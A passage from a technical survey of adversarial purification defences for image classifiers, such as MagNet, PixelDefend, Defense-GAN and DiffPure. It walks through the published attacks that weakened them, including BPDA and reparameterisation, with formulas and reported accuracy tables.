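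The 80% figure comes from a test using an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. A confidence setting, κ, determines how far past the decision boundary the attack must go. Meng and Chen removed the detectors, which the attack could not handle, set κ to 0 and attacked one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy was 0.0% or 0.1% when the defence used the attacked autoencoder, between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used a different one, and about 81% when it chose one at random.

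That 81% is roughly what we would expect if the attacker guessed which autoencoder was in use, since the guess is right one time in eight and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The transfer between autoencoders was also an easy test for the defence. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary for one autoencoder, so a slight difference in another can undo it. A stronger attacker would look for one perturbation that fools many autoencoders.

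Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did exactly that. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell_j(x')+d\sum_j\max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

Here x′ is the altered image. The term ℓ_j falls as the classifier, given reformer j's output, scores the attacker's chosen class higher relative to the highest-scoring other class, and it stops falling once the chosen class leads by κ = 1. D_j is the score of detector j and τ_j its threshold, so the last sum penalises images that the detectors would reject. The attackers made their copies of the detectors stricter than the defender's, with a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed the copies would usually pass the originals. The attack took gradients through the copies and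 never used the defender's parameters, so it met the grey-box rules.

The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. It includes APE-GAN, a related defence that Carlini and Wagner also attacked. Distances are mean ℓ2 lengths.

| Defence | Dataset | Attack success | Distance without defence | Distance with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
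| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |

MagNet made the attacker's perturbations 37% larger in ℓ2 norm on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. The average perturbation on CIFAR-10 was still below 0.5, the customary ℓ2 budget. Even these gains may be overstated, because Carlini and Wagner did not tune their attack's settings.

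*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) examines perturbations that keep the sum of absolute pixel changes small, rather than the Euclidean length. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective against such examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the attacker is unaware of the defence.

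### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) trained their purifier, *APE-GAN*, as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. APE-GAN's generator receives an adversarial example and is trained to return a clean-looking image. Shen and colleagues reported that the defence resisted five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained it on adversarial examples from a one-step gradient attack, so unlike MagNet, it needed examples of the perturbations it was meant to remove.

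This time Carlini and Wagner did not need copies and ran their standard attack on the generator and classifier together, with exact gradients. It succeeded on every image. They also measured distances from the original images, apparently using larger perturbations than the minimal ones in the table. The adversarial examples were 4.3 away on average, and the generator increased this to 5.8, as projection onto a curved set can. It also made faint lines from the attack more visible.

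### Purification with a variational autoencoder

Later work replaced the plain autoencoder with a variational one, whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), instead of a single code. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-D_{KL}\big[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces x well from its code. The second penalises codes that are unusual under a fixed normal distribution p(z). The ELBO therefore measures how typical an image is under the model, as well as how well the model reconstructs it. *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* used a variational autoencoder to project face images, and considered both on-manifold and ordinary attacks.

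Unlike MagNet, *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains the classifier together with the autoencoder and gives it the latent code instead of the reconstructed image. At test time, the defender uses PGD to search for a correction of at most 8/255 per pixel value that raises the ELBO of the incoming image. The search runs for 32 steps from each of 16 random starts, and the classifier receives the best-scoring result.

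Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for robustness. Suppose that an ideal classifier, which matches human judgement, correctly labels every image within a distance τ of the clean image x. Suppose also that the autoencoder reconstructs x with an error of at most κ, where κ ≤ τ, and that for every code z the real classifier gives the label that the ideal classifier would give to the decoded image. Then a purifier exists that makes the system robust to every perturbation of length up to (τ − κ)/2.

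The proof uses the triangle inequality. The attack moves x by at most (τ − κ)/2. The purifier then searches within the same distance of the attacked image for one with a reconstruction error of at most κ. At least one exists, because x itself meets both conditions. Any image the purifier finds is within τ − κ of x, so its reconstruction is within τ of x. The ideal classifier labels that reconstruction correctly, and the real classifier gives it the same label.

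The assumption of agreement for every code does most of the work. It rules out the case in which the decoder draws a recognisable horse and the classifier, reading the same code, answers "ship". Joint training encourages agreement without guaranteeing it, and nobody has an ideal classifier to check it against. The distances are demanding too. A guarantee at 8/255 needs τ to be at least 16/255 plus κ, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 can already alter what people see in some CIFAR-10 images. In the ℓ∞ norm, κ is the error at the worst pixel value, and the CIFAR-10 reconstructions are blurry. The theorem motivates the design, but it does not certify the measured accuracies, all for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

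| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack on the classifier alone | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no purification | 94.82% | 0.04% | – |
| ResNet-50, variational purifier | 85.12% | 63.16% | 57.15% |
| Small ResNet, variational purifier | 77.97% | 58.78% | 47.43% |
| Small ResNet, plain autoencoder | 87.80% | 13.74% | 0.70% |

In the AutoAttack column, the attacker ignores the purifier. BPDA accounts for it only partly. It differentiates through the encoder and the classifier but treats the 32 search steps as if they left the image unchanged. An attack with exact gradients through the search might lower the 57.15% further.

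A search that only reduces reconstruction error leaves 0.70% accuracy with a plain autoencoder and 43.02% with the variational model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from how the variational model learned its codes, and switching the search to the ELBO adds only four points. The method scales poorly with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, purification lowers clean accuracy from 72.37% to 42.96% and leaves 16.87% under BPDA. It also makes classification roughly a hundred times slower.

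### Image compression as a purifier

A learned image codec is an autoencoder with a limit on the number of bits in its code. Because lossy compression discards details that people barely notice, it might also discard perturbations. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) found that two learned codecs, HiFiC and ELIC, had advantages over JPEG as defences, and that compressing an image several times in a row made the defence much stronger. It also reported that white-box attacks weakened the defence.

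Much of the same team then tested the idea harder in *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 50 rounds of JPEG compression on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. PGD left 67.92% accuracy when it used gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when it used gradients through a single round. The repeated rounds had made the full gradients useless to the attack without making the classifier robust.

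They then compared codecs by realism, which measures how closely the distribution of reconstructed images matches that of natural images. Realism differs from fidelity to the original. If compression removes the texture of a tree's leaves, a codec trained for fidelity leaves a blur, while one trained for realism generates a plausible texture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. Without a codec, its clean accuracy is about 80%. HiFiC is a more realistic relative of Hyperprior, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting.

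| Codec | Clean accuracy | PGD with gradients through the codec | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.72% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 6.65% | 6.65% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 8.60% | 8.60% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 23.92% | 21.18% |

Differentiating through an autoencoder can still be misleading, as it was with the Hyperprior codec. The codec's gradients were so uninformative that replacing them with random numbers hardly changed the result. Accuracy collapsed when Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the codec and took gradients through that network instead.

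The realistic codecs were more accurate under attack, but the PGD attacks in the table took only ten steps. With 400 steps, CRDR's accuracy at 8/255 was 6.46% with high realism and 1.52% with low realism. At 4/255 it was 19.22% and 7.68%. Part of this gap is present without any attack, because accuracy on clean images is 16 percentage points higher with high realism. But at 4/255, the high-realism setting still kept nearly twice as large a share of its clean accuracy.

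Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a codec harder to attack for reasons other than bad gradients. They found that raising the realism setting did not make the loss surface rougher. Bad gradients still play some part, since both settings had a much rougher loss surface than the classifier alone, and the strongest attack on high-realism CRDR used gradients from a lower-realism setting instead of the true ones. Accuracy at 8/255 was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, so the final accuracy figures are probably too high.

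Successful perturbations followed the edges of objects. At high realism, they also changed the texture that the decoder synthesised, so the reconstruction still looked natural. One would expect this from an attack that stays close to the learned manifold, where better projection cannot remove it.

### Projection combined with adversarial training

If projection removes a part of the perturbation that adversarial training does not handle, combining the two should improve robustness more than adversarial training alone. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) report a large gain from this combination in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*. They train an autoencoder M on clean images, freeze it and place it in front of the classifier F during adversarial training, so that the training perturbations δ maximise the loss of F(M(x + δ)).

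Adding the autoencoder to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 83.75% to 82.34% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 48.45% to 82.20%, only 0.14 points below the combined system's clean accuracy. But Li and colleagues state that the autoencoder must stay undetected, because an attacker who knew of it could target it together with the classifier and greatly weaken the defence. Their main results therefore apply to an attacker who does not know that the autoencoder exists. The paper's tables include no results for attacks through the autoencoder, although the training procedure computes such an attack for every batch.

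Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. A network trained only on clean images to imitate a larger network had 1.86% accuracy under AutoAttack without the autoencoder and 77.74% with it. The autoencoder has three layers of three 3 × 3 filters each, for a total of 252 parameters, and each output pixel depends on a 7 × 7 patch of input pixels. An autoencoder this small can smooth an image, but it cannot model what horses or ships look like.

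Attacks computed on other networks better show what the autoencoder adds. AutoAttack perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-34 reduced accuracy to 61.94% without the autoencoder and 63.96% with it. This attack did far more damage than the supposedly stronger one that left accuracy at 82.20%, even though the attacker had no access to the defended model. When the perturbations came from VGG-16 instead, the autoencoder lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.36% to 66.61%. After longer training, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points against the ResNet-34 perturbations and 3.4 points against the VGG-16 ones.

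Li and colleagues suggest training many autoencoders to confuse the attacker and keeping spares to swap in if the chosen one is discovered. MagNet also relies on a random choice among autoencoders, and the obvious response is Carlini and Wagner's attack, in which the attacker trains their own copies. Training these copies would take little compute, since each has only 252 parameters and the training set is public.

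Two other tests put a projector in front of an already robust classifier and used attacks that accounted for the projector. Yang and colleagues added their variational purifier to an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 58.65% under AutoAttack without purification and 60.52% under BPDA with it, a gain of 1.9 points. Clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and the true gain may be smaller because BPDA skips the purifier's search steps.

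Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench, and it lowered both clean and robust accuracy for all of them. For one large network, clean accuracy fell from 78.98% to 77.10%, and accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 65.12% to 60.18%. They suggest that compression may discard features that robust classifiers rely on. Alternatively, adversarial training may have fitted these networks so closely to clean images and PGD perturbations that the codec's small distortions cause errors.

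## Generative models as projectors: PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

A generative model learns the distribution of natural images. Some models can calculate how probable an image is, while others can only produce new images, but a purifier can use either kind. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) searches near the input for an image to which its model assigns a higher probability. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches the images its model can produce for the one closest to the input. Attacks published in 2018 removed much of the robustness claimed for both defences.

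### A more probable image nearby

Song and colleagues start from the hypothesis that adversarial examples mostly lie where natural images are improbable. They measure probability with a PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(X)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

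Training uses clean images and no labels. The probability of a CIFAR-10 image is a product of 3,072 factors, one for each pixel value. If a perturbation makes each value only 1% less probable, the whole image becomes more than 20 trillion times less probable.

Adversarial perturbations of up to 8 colour steps lowered the probability of CIFAR-10 images, so perturbed images can be detected by their low probability. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the incoming image, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). An image that is more probable than only 99 of 50,000 training images gets a p-value of 0.002. But random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, and the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. A low probability therefore shows that an image has been changed, but not why a classifier mislabels it.

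To purify an incoming image X, one would ideally solve

$$\max_{X^*}\;p(X^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|X^*-X\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$$

Finding the most probable image in the permitted range exactly takes too much computation, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually ended at images less probable than the incoming one. PixelDefend instead fixes one value at a time, starting in the top-left corner. The PixelCNN assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible next values, given those already fixed, and PixelDefend picks the most probable one within ε_defend of the incoming value. Because PixelDefend never revisits a value, it can miss the most probable image in the range.

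With ε_defend = 16 and an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 intensity levels, the original image always lies within the purifier's search radius. But nothing in the method identifies the original, so the purifier may return an image that differs from it by up to 24 levels per pixel. A very large radius would turn every input into the same highly probable picture.

The table gives Song and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 colour steps. Adaptive PixelDefend leaves an image unchanged if its probability is above a threshold, which was chosen using knowledge of the attacks.

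| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Strongest attack on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 92% | 0% |
| ResNet with PixelDefend | 85% | 46% |
| VGG | 89% | 0% |
| VGG with PixelDefend | 82% | 61% |
| ResNet trained on multi-step attacks | 87% | 32% |
| ResNet trained on one-step attacks | 91% | 0% |
| The same with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 70% |

Song and colleagues present this as an improvement from 32% to 70%, but the comparison is uneven. The attack on the network trained on multi-step attacks targeted the whole system, since that system is only a classifier, while the attacks on the purified networks ignored the purifier. Even so, the plain ResNet with PixelDefend lost 39 percentage points of accuracy.

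### Why an end-to-end attack looked impractical

Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think that an attack on the purifier and classifier together would fail. They had tried such an attack, using a differentiable version of the purifier that unrolled its whole sequence of predictions into one very deep network. The gradient vanished in backpropagation, and the "adversarial" images were identical to the originals. Producing 100 of them took about ten hours on one graphics card.

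Their second reason was that gradient methods had already failed to find more probable images, so an attacker who relied on gradients should struggle too. Their third was that the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately and shared no parameters. A change that makes an image more probable should therefore have little to do with a change that makes the classifier err, so it should be hard to fool both at once.

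The first two reasons concern one way of computing the attack, and would hold equally for a classifier with no robustness behind a purifier with bad gradients. The third concerns the system itself, but it overstates what the attacker must do. The attacker doesn't need to make the image more probable, only to get the purifier's output, whatever its probability, onto the wrong side of a decision boundary. Song and colleagues said they would publish their code and invited others to attack it.

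### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided the unrolled network. In the chain-rule formula for the defended system's gradient, all the trouble comes from J_g, the matrix of the purifier's derivatives. But a purifier should hardly change its input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the function that leaves its input exactly unchanged has the identity matrix as its derivative. Putting the identity in place of J_g gives

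$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),y)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)}$$

In the simplest form of BPDA, the attacker runs the real purifier on the current image x̂ at each step, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image g(x̂), and applies that gradient to x̂. The attacker then clips the perturbation to the budget and repeats. Each step runs the purifier once and doesn't require its derivative. At the 3.6 images per second that Song and colleagues report for PixelDefend, purification for 100 steps takes about half a minute per image.

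g(x) ≈ x does not imply that J_g is close to the identity. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for example, changes its input by at most one half, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Over several whole numbers, however, the rounded value rises on average as fast as the input, and an attack that takes many steps depends on this average. Individual BPDA steps are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them.

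The general method replaces any layer that lacks usable gradients with a similar differentiable function, but only when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks on PixelDefend were completely ineffective when they used the substitute in the forward pass too. If the substitute is the identity, such an attack targets the classifier without its purifier. Running the real purifier in the forward pass lets the attacker see which changes survive purification.

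BPDA can still overestimate robustness considerably. In the flat-subspace example, the identity approximation gives w instead of the true gradient Pw, so BPDA moves along −w and needs a perturbation of length 3.16 to flip the point, although 1.0 is enough. Evaluating the gradient at g(x̂) doesn't help here because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, but BPDA can adjust when it attacks a deep network, whose gradient varies with the input.

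BPDA lowered PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (8/255). Athalye and colleagues used a newer PixelCNN than the original system and a classifier with 95% clean accuracy instead of 92%, but neither change is likely to explain the 37-point gap. They also put PixelDefend in front of a network adversarially trained with Madry and colleagues' method and found that the combination was no more robust than the network alone, which had 47% accuracy under attack.

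### Defense-GAN and the search over latent codes

Defense-GAN uses the generator G of a generative adversarial network. G turns a short vector z, called a latent code, into an image. After training on clean images without labels, the set of all images G(z) serves as the data manifold. For an incoming image x, the defender looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

and classifies G(z*) instead of x. PixelDefend limits how far the image may move but does not force the result onto a manifold. Defense-GAN does the reverse, since its output is always something the generator can draw, however far that is from the input.

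The distance has many local minima as a function of z. If x is an image of a 4, for example, gradient descent might start near the code of a 9 and settle on the 9 closest to x. The defender therefore starts from R random codes, takes L gradient steps from each and keeps the reconstruction closest to x. The table shows Samangouei and colleagues' results on MNIST for a classifier trained on reconstructions. The attack takes one gradient step, computed on a substitute network, with a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

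| Restarts R | Steps L | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 100 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 10 | 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

The number of restarts affects accuracy most. With a single start, the defended classifier misclassifies three in ten clean digits. More search steps also improve accuracy on clean images, but beyond several hundred they reduce accuracy under attack. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a longer search begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

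With L = 200 gradient-descent steps and R = 10 random restarts, Defense-GAN reports between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on MNIST across four classifiers and three white-box attacks. The paper identifies this search as the main difference from MagNet, which uses an encoder, and says that it makes the defence more robust. An attacker would have to backpropagate through all L steps, which the paper describes as increasingly prohibitive as L grows.

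As further evidence, they report that one classifier's accuracy under a one-step attack was 98.8% when the defence used 200 search steps, but only 94.7% when it used 25. However, the table shows that a different classifier had 92.7% accuracy on clean images at 25 steps. Much of the four-point difference could therefore come from poor reconstructions rather than the attack.

### Adversarial examples on the generator's manifold

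An attacker can avoid differentiating through the search by a change of variable, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterisation. Suppose that a function h has the property g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, so the purifier leaves all its outputs unchanged. If the attacker considers only images of the form x′ = h(z), then

$$f(g(x'))=f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z))$$

and the purifier drops out of the calculation. For an ideal version of Defense-GAN, h is simply the generator. If x′ = G(z′), the distance ‖G(z) − x′‖ reaches zero at z = z′, so a perfect projector returns x′ itself. The attacker therefore solves

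$$\min_z\;\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

where x is the original image and ℓ is small when the classifier mislabels G(z). The constant c sets how much the error counts against the distance. The search starts at the code whose image is closest to x, and each step needs a gradient through G only once.

Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per image on MNIST, which took under a minute, and found an on-manifold adversarial example for every image. These examples needed perturbations with an average Euclidean length of about 2.1, which is 1.46 times the 1.45 needed to fool the undefended classifier. A perfect projector would therefore force the attacker to make larger changes, but it would not stop the attack, because the classifier also makes mistakes on the manifold, close to real digits, and projection cannot correct those.

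These images did not fool Defense-GAN as implemented. Its search takes a limited number of steps from random starts, so it rarely recovers z′ exactly. It returns a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, running the real search on the forward pass and treating it as the identity function when computing gradients. This attack succeeded on 45% of the images.

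They therefore reported two figures. Their best attack on the actual program left 55% accuracy. The 0% applies to the principle behind the program, that projecting onto the generator's range makes a classifier safe. The difference comes entirely from errors in the projection. If a developer improved the search until it projected exactly, the on-manifold images would fool the classifier every time.

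In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) closed most of that gap. Since the real projector lands near z′ instead of on it, they looked for on-manifold images that the classifier still mislabels after a small random displacement. At each step they added 100 random displacements of fixed length to G(z) and averaged the results, which is a form of EOT. With Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%. With the original 200 steps and 10 restarts, where the search varies more from run to run, they tried several displacement lengths for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%.

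The 55% figure is therefore out of date. However, the perturbations are large: Jalal and colleagues kept the earlier attack's limit of 0.0051 per pixel, which is a Euclidean length of 4.0 for a 784-pixel digit. Their result shows that Defense-GAN fails at this limit, but not how much accuracy it keeps at 1.5, the limit they chose for training their own defence.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

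Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 conference, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, though one was, strictly speaking, a detector, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these seven completely and Defense-GAN partially.

Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary between calls because the defence draws random numbers. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as a search loop, where multiplying many derivatives gives a number too small or too large to use. The table gives an example of each, with accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

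| Kind | Defence | Remedy | Claimed | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Vanishing | PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. The row changes only in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. The 30% accuracy that remained under attack was well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging gradients over those choices broke the defence.

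Reparameterisation, the other remedy for vanishing gradients, requires a function whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged. A generator provides one directly, but PixelDefend has no generator of this kind, so BPDA was the natural choice against it.

Athalye and colleagues also list five results that should make an evaluator suspect obfuscated gradients. One is that single-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck. Another is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker has more information. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but 67% under perturbations computed on a different network. The tiny autoencoder that Li and colleagues combined with adversarial training showed the same pattern.

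An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a success rate below 100% is a third sign. Samangouei and colleagues tried such an attack through Defense-GAN's unrolled search, and according to Athalye and colleagues it fooled the weakest model 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. It is also suspicious if 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation limit include adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

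The last sign is that a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include a clear example that doesn't involve purification. A ResNet trained on one-step attacks had 88% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 2 colour steps, and 91% with budgets of 8 and 16. Under a multi-step attack, its accuracy was 24%, 7% and 0% at the same budgets.

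Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence can avoid all five signs and still have misleading gradients. They also reject Song and colleagues' argument that a defence is harder to break if attacking it takes more computation, because a classifier is no more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

### Adversarial training on pairs of latent codes

If the classifier errs on the manifold, one could train it there. The Robust Manifold Defense does this with a search for two latent codes that produce nearly the same image but different classifier outputs:

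$$\max_{z,z'}\;L\big(f(G(z)),f(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here L measures how much the two outputs differ, and η is the largest distance between a real image and the nearest image that the generator can produce. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker moves a real image x by at most ε to x′, and both lie within η of their projections G(z) and G(z′). The distance from G(z) to x is at most η, from x to x′ at most ε, and from x′ to G(z′) at most η, so the two projections are at most 2η + ε apart. Any successful attack on a projection defence that rejects inputs farther than η from the manifold must therefore correspond to a pair within this limit. Jalal and colleagues call the search an "overpowered" attack because it can choose both images and needn't start from a real one.

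For training, they raise the limit to 2η + 2ε because the finished system has no projector, so x′ may be up to η + ε from the manifold. The training objective adds the difference found by the search to the ordinary loss on labelled images. The pairs need no labels, because the classifier is only trained to give both images the same output. The search space has far fewer dimensions than image space, which should make strong attacks easier to find. If the generator is poor, η is large, and the classifier has to give the same output for images that really differ.

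On MNIST, Jalal and colleagues started with a network trained by Madry and colleagues' method at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. They then found 50 pairs, took one small training step on them and returned to ordinary adversarial training for five epochs. They repeated this cycle about ten times. Their generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder. The table gives accuracy on real test images under a 40-step PGD attack. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

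| Training | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' method | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| With pairs of latent codes | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The results at the larger budget are a reason for caution. All three networks were trained against perturbations of length 1.5. When the budget is raised to 2.5, the new network loses only one point while the other two lose 14 and 22, which resembles the last of the five warning signs. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 hardly changed any of the figures, but extra steps wouldn't change them if the gradient were bad. A gradient-free attack, or perturbations computed on one of the other networks, would be a better check.

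The gain also seems large for about ten training steps on some 500 pairs. Jalal and colleagues suggest that training on the pairs moves the network out of a local optimum, so that further adversarial training can reach a better one. If so, the pairs may help mainly by disturbing the weights, and a random change to the weights might work as well.

A second experiment trained a network to classify faces as male or female. Before the new training, the network gave different labels to the two faces in 57% of the valid pairs that the search found, and afterwards in 22%. The rate can't be expected to reach zero, because a generator can change one face gradually into another, and a classifier that uses both labels must switch somewhere along the way, between two almost identical faces. Training can make the classifier less confident there. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its outputs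 for the two faces in a pair, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

### Images too varied for the generator

*Defense-GAN* reports tests on images of digits, clothing and faces. On CIFAR-10, the method fails even without an attack. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with *Defense-GAN*, reports that the defence lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 44%.

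The search for z is part of the problem. In a comparison of search methods on CIFAR-10, direct gradient descent gave the smallest squared error, 0.03, but only 44% accuracy. An encoder that predicts z in a single pass had a squared error of 0.10 and 59% accuracy. Lin and colleagues had trained it on the generator's own images, with a second network that penalised unnatural reconstructions. The nearest image in pixel distance is often not the one that best preserves the class. Autoencoders lose small features such as a bird's beak for the same reason.

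Their improved defence, InvGAN, starts the search from the encoder's guess. It needs no restarts and far fewer steps, and with a stronger generator it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66%. Attacks lowered that to 60% and 58%, but they were computed on the classifier alone, without the purifier. Lin and colleagues also tried BPDA on CIFAR-10 but reported no accuracy, because the attack produced clearly visible noise. They took this as a sign that small perturbations rarely fool InvGAN. But the identity approximation is poor for a purifier that changes its input so much, so the attack may have failed to find the small perturbations that work.

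On MNIST, they report 87% accuracy under BPDA for InvGAN and 79% for Defense-GAN, far above the 3% and 5% to which Jalal and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN. They also used an even weaker version of reparameterisation, which took gradients through the encoder and generator instead of searching over z, and left even the undefended classifiers at 72% on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN date from 2017 and 2018, when PixelCNNs and small GANs were among the best image models. Diffusion models, which handle varied photographs much better, have since replaced them as projectors, most prominently in DiffPure (2022).

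## Diffusion models as projectors: DiffPure and certified denoising

A diffusion model is a network trained to recover images after Gaussian noise of known strength has been added to them. To produce a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used such a model as a purifier called DiffPure. It adds noise to the incoming image and relies on the model to remove the attacker's perturbation along with the noise.

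### Adding and removing noise

Time t runs from 0, where images are clean, to 1, where they are pure noise. DiffPure first takes the incoming image x to a chosen time t*:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is an array of independent standard normal numbers, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule for this type of model, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 colour steps relative to the image, whereas the attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps.

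The reverse process takes the noisy image back to time 0. It needs the score, ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the probability density of images that have been noised to time t. The score is the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable fastest. Nobody knows p_t, but a network can learn the score by learning to denoise, because

$$\nabla\log p_t(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x]-x}{1-\alpha}$$

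The expectation is the average of all clean images x₀, weighted by their probability given the noisy image x. A denoiser trained on squared error learns this average. One network s_θ(x, t), the score model, is used for all noise levels.

Each reverse step, of length Δ, makes three changes to the image:

$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\Delta\,x+\beta(t)\Delta\,s_\theta(x,t)+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

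Here β(t) is the rate at which noise was added at time t. The first change reverses the shrinking of the image by √α, the second moves the image along the score, and the third adds a little fresh noise z. Nie and colleagues used Δ = 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 steps. An unmodified classifier then labels the result.

### Why the output should be natural and close to the input

If the score model were exact, the reverse process would pick at random from the clean images that could have led to x(t*). Let u = x(t*)/√α be the noisy image, scaled back to its original contrast. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending at a clean image v is

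$$\Pr(v\mid x(t^*))\;\propto\;p(v)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha\,\|v-u\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big)$$

The factor p(v) favours natural images, and the exponential favours images near u, so DiffPure is a soft version of projection. It almost never outputs an image that is off the manifold or far from u. Raising t* makes the exponential favour nearby images less strongly, so the output can lie further from u.

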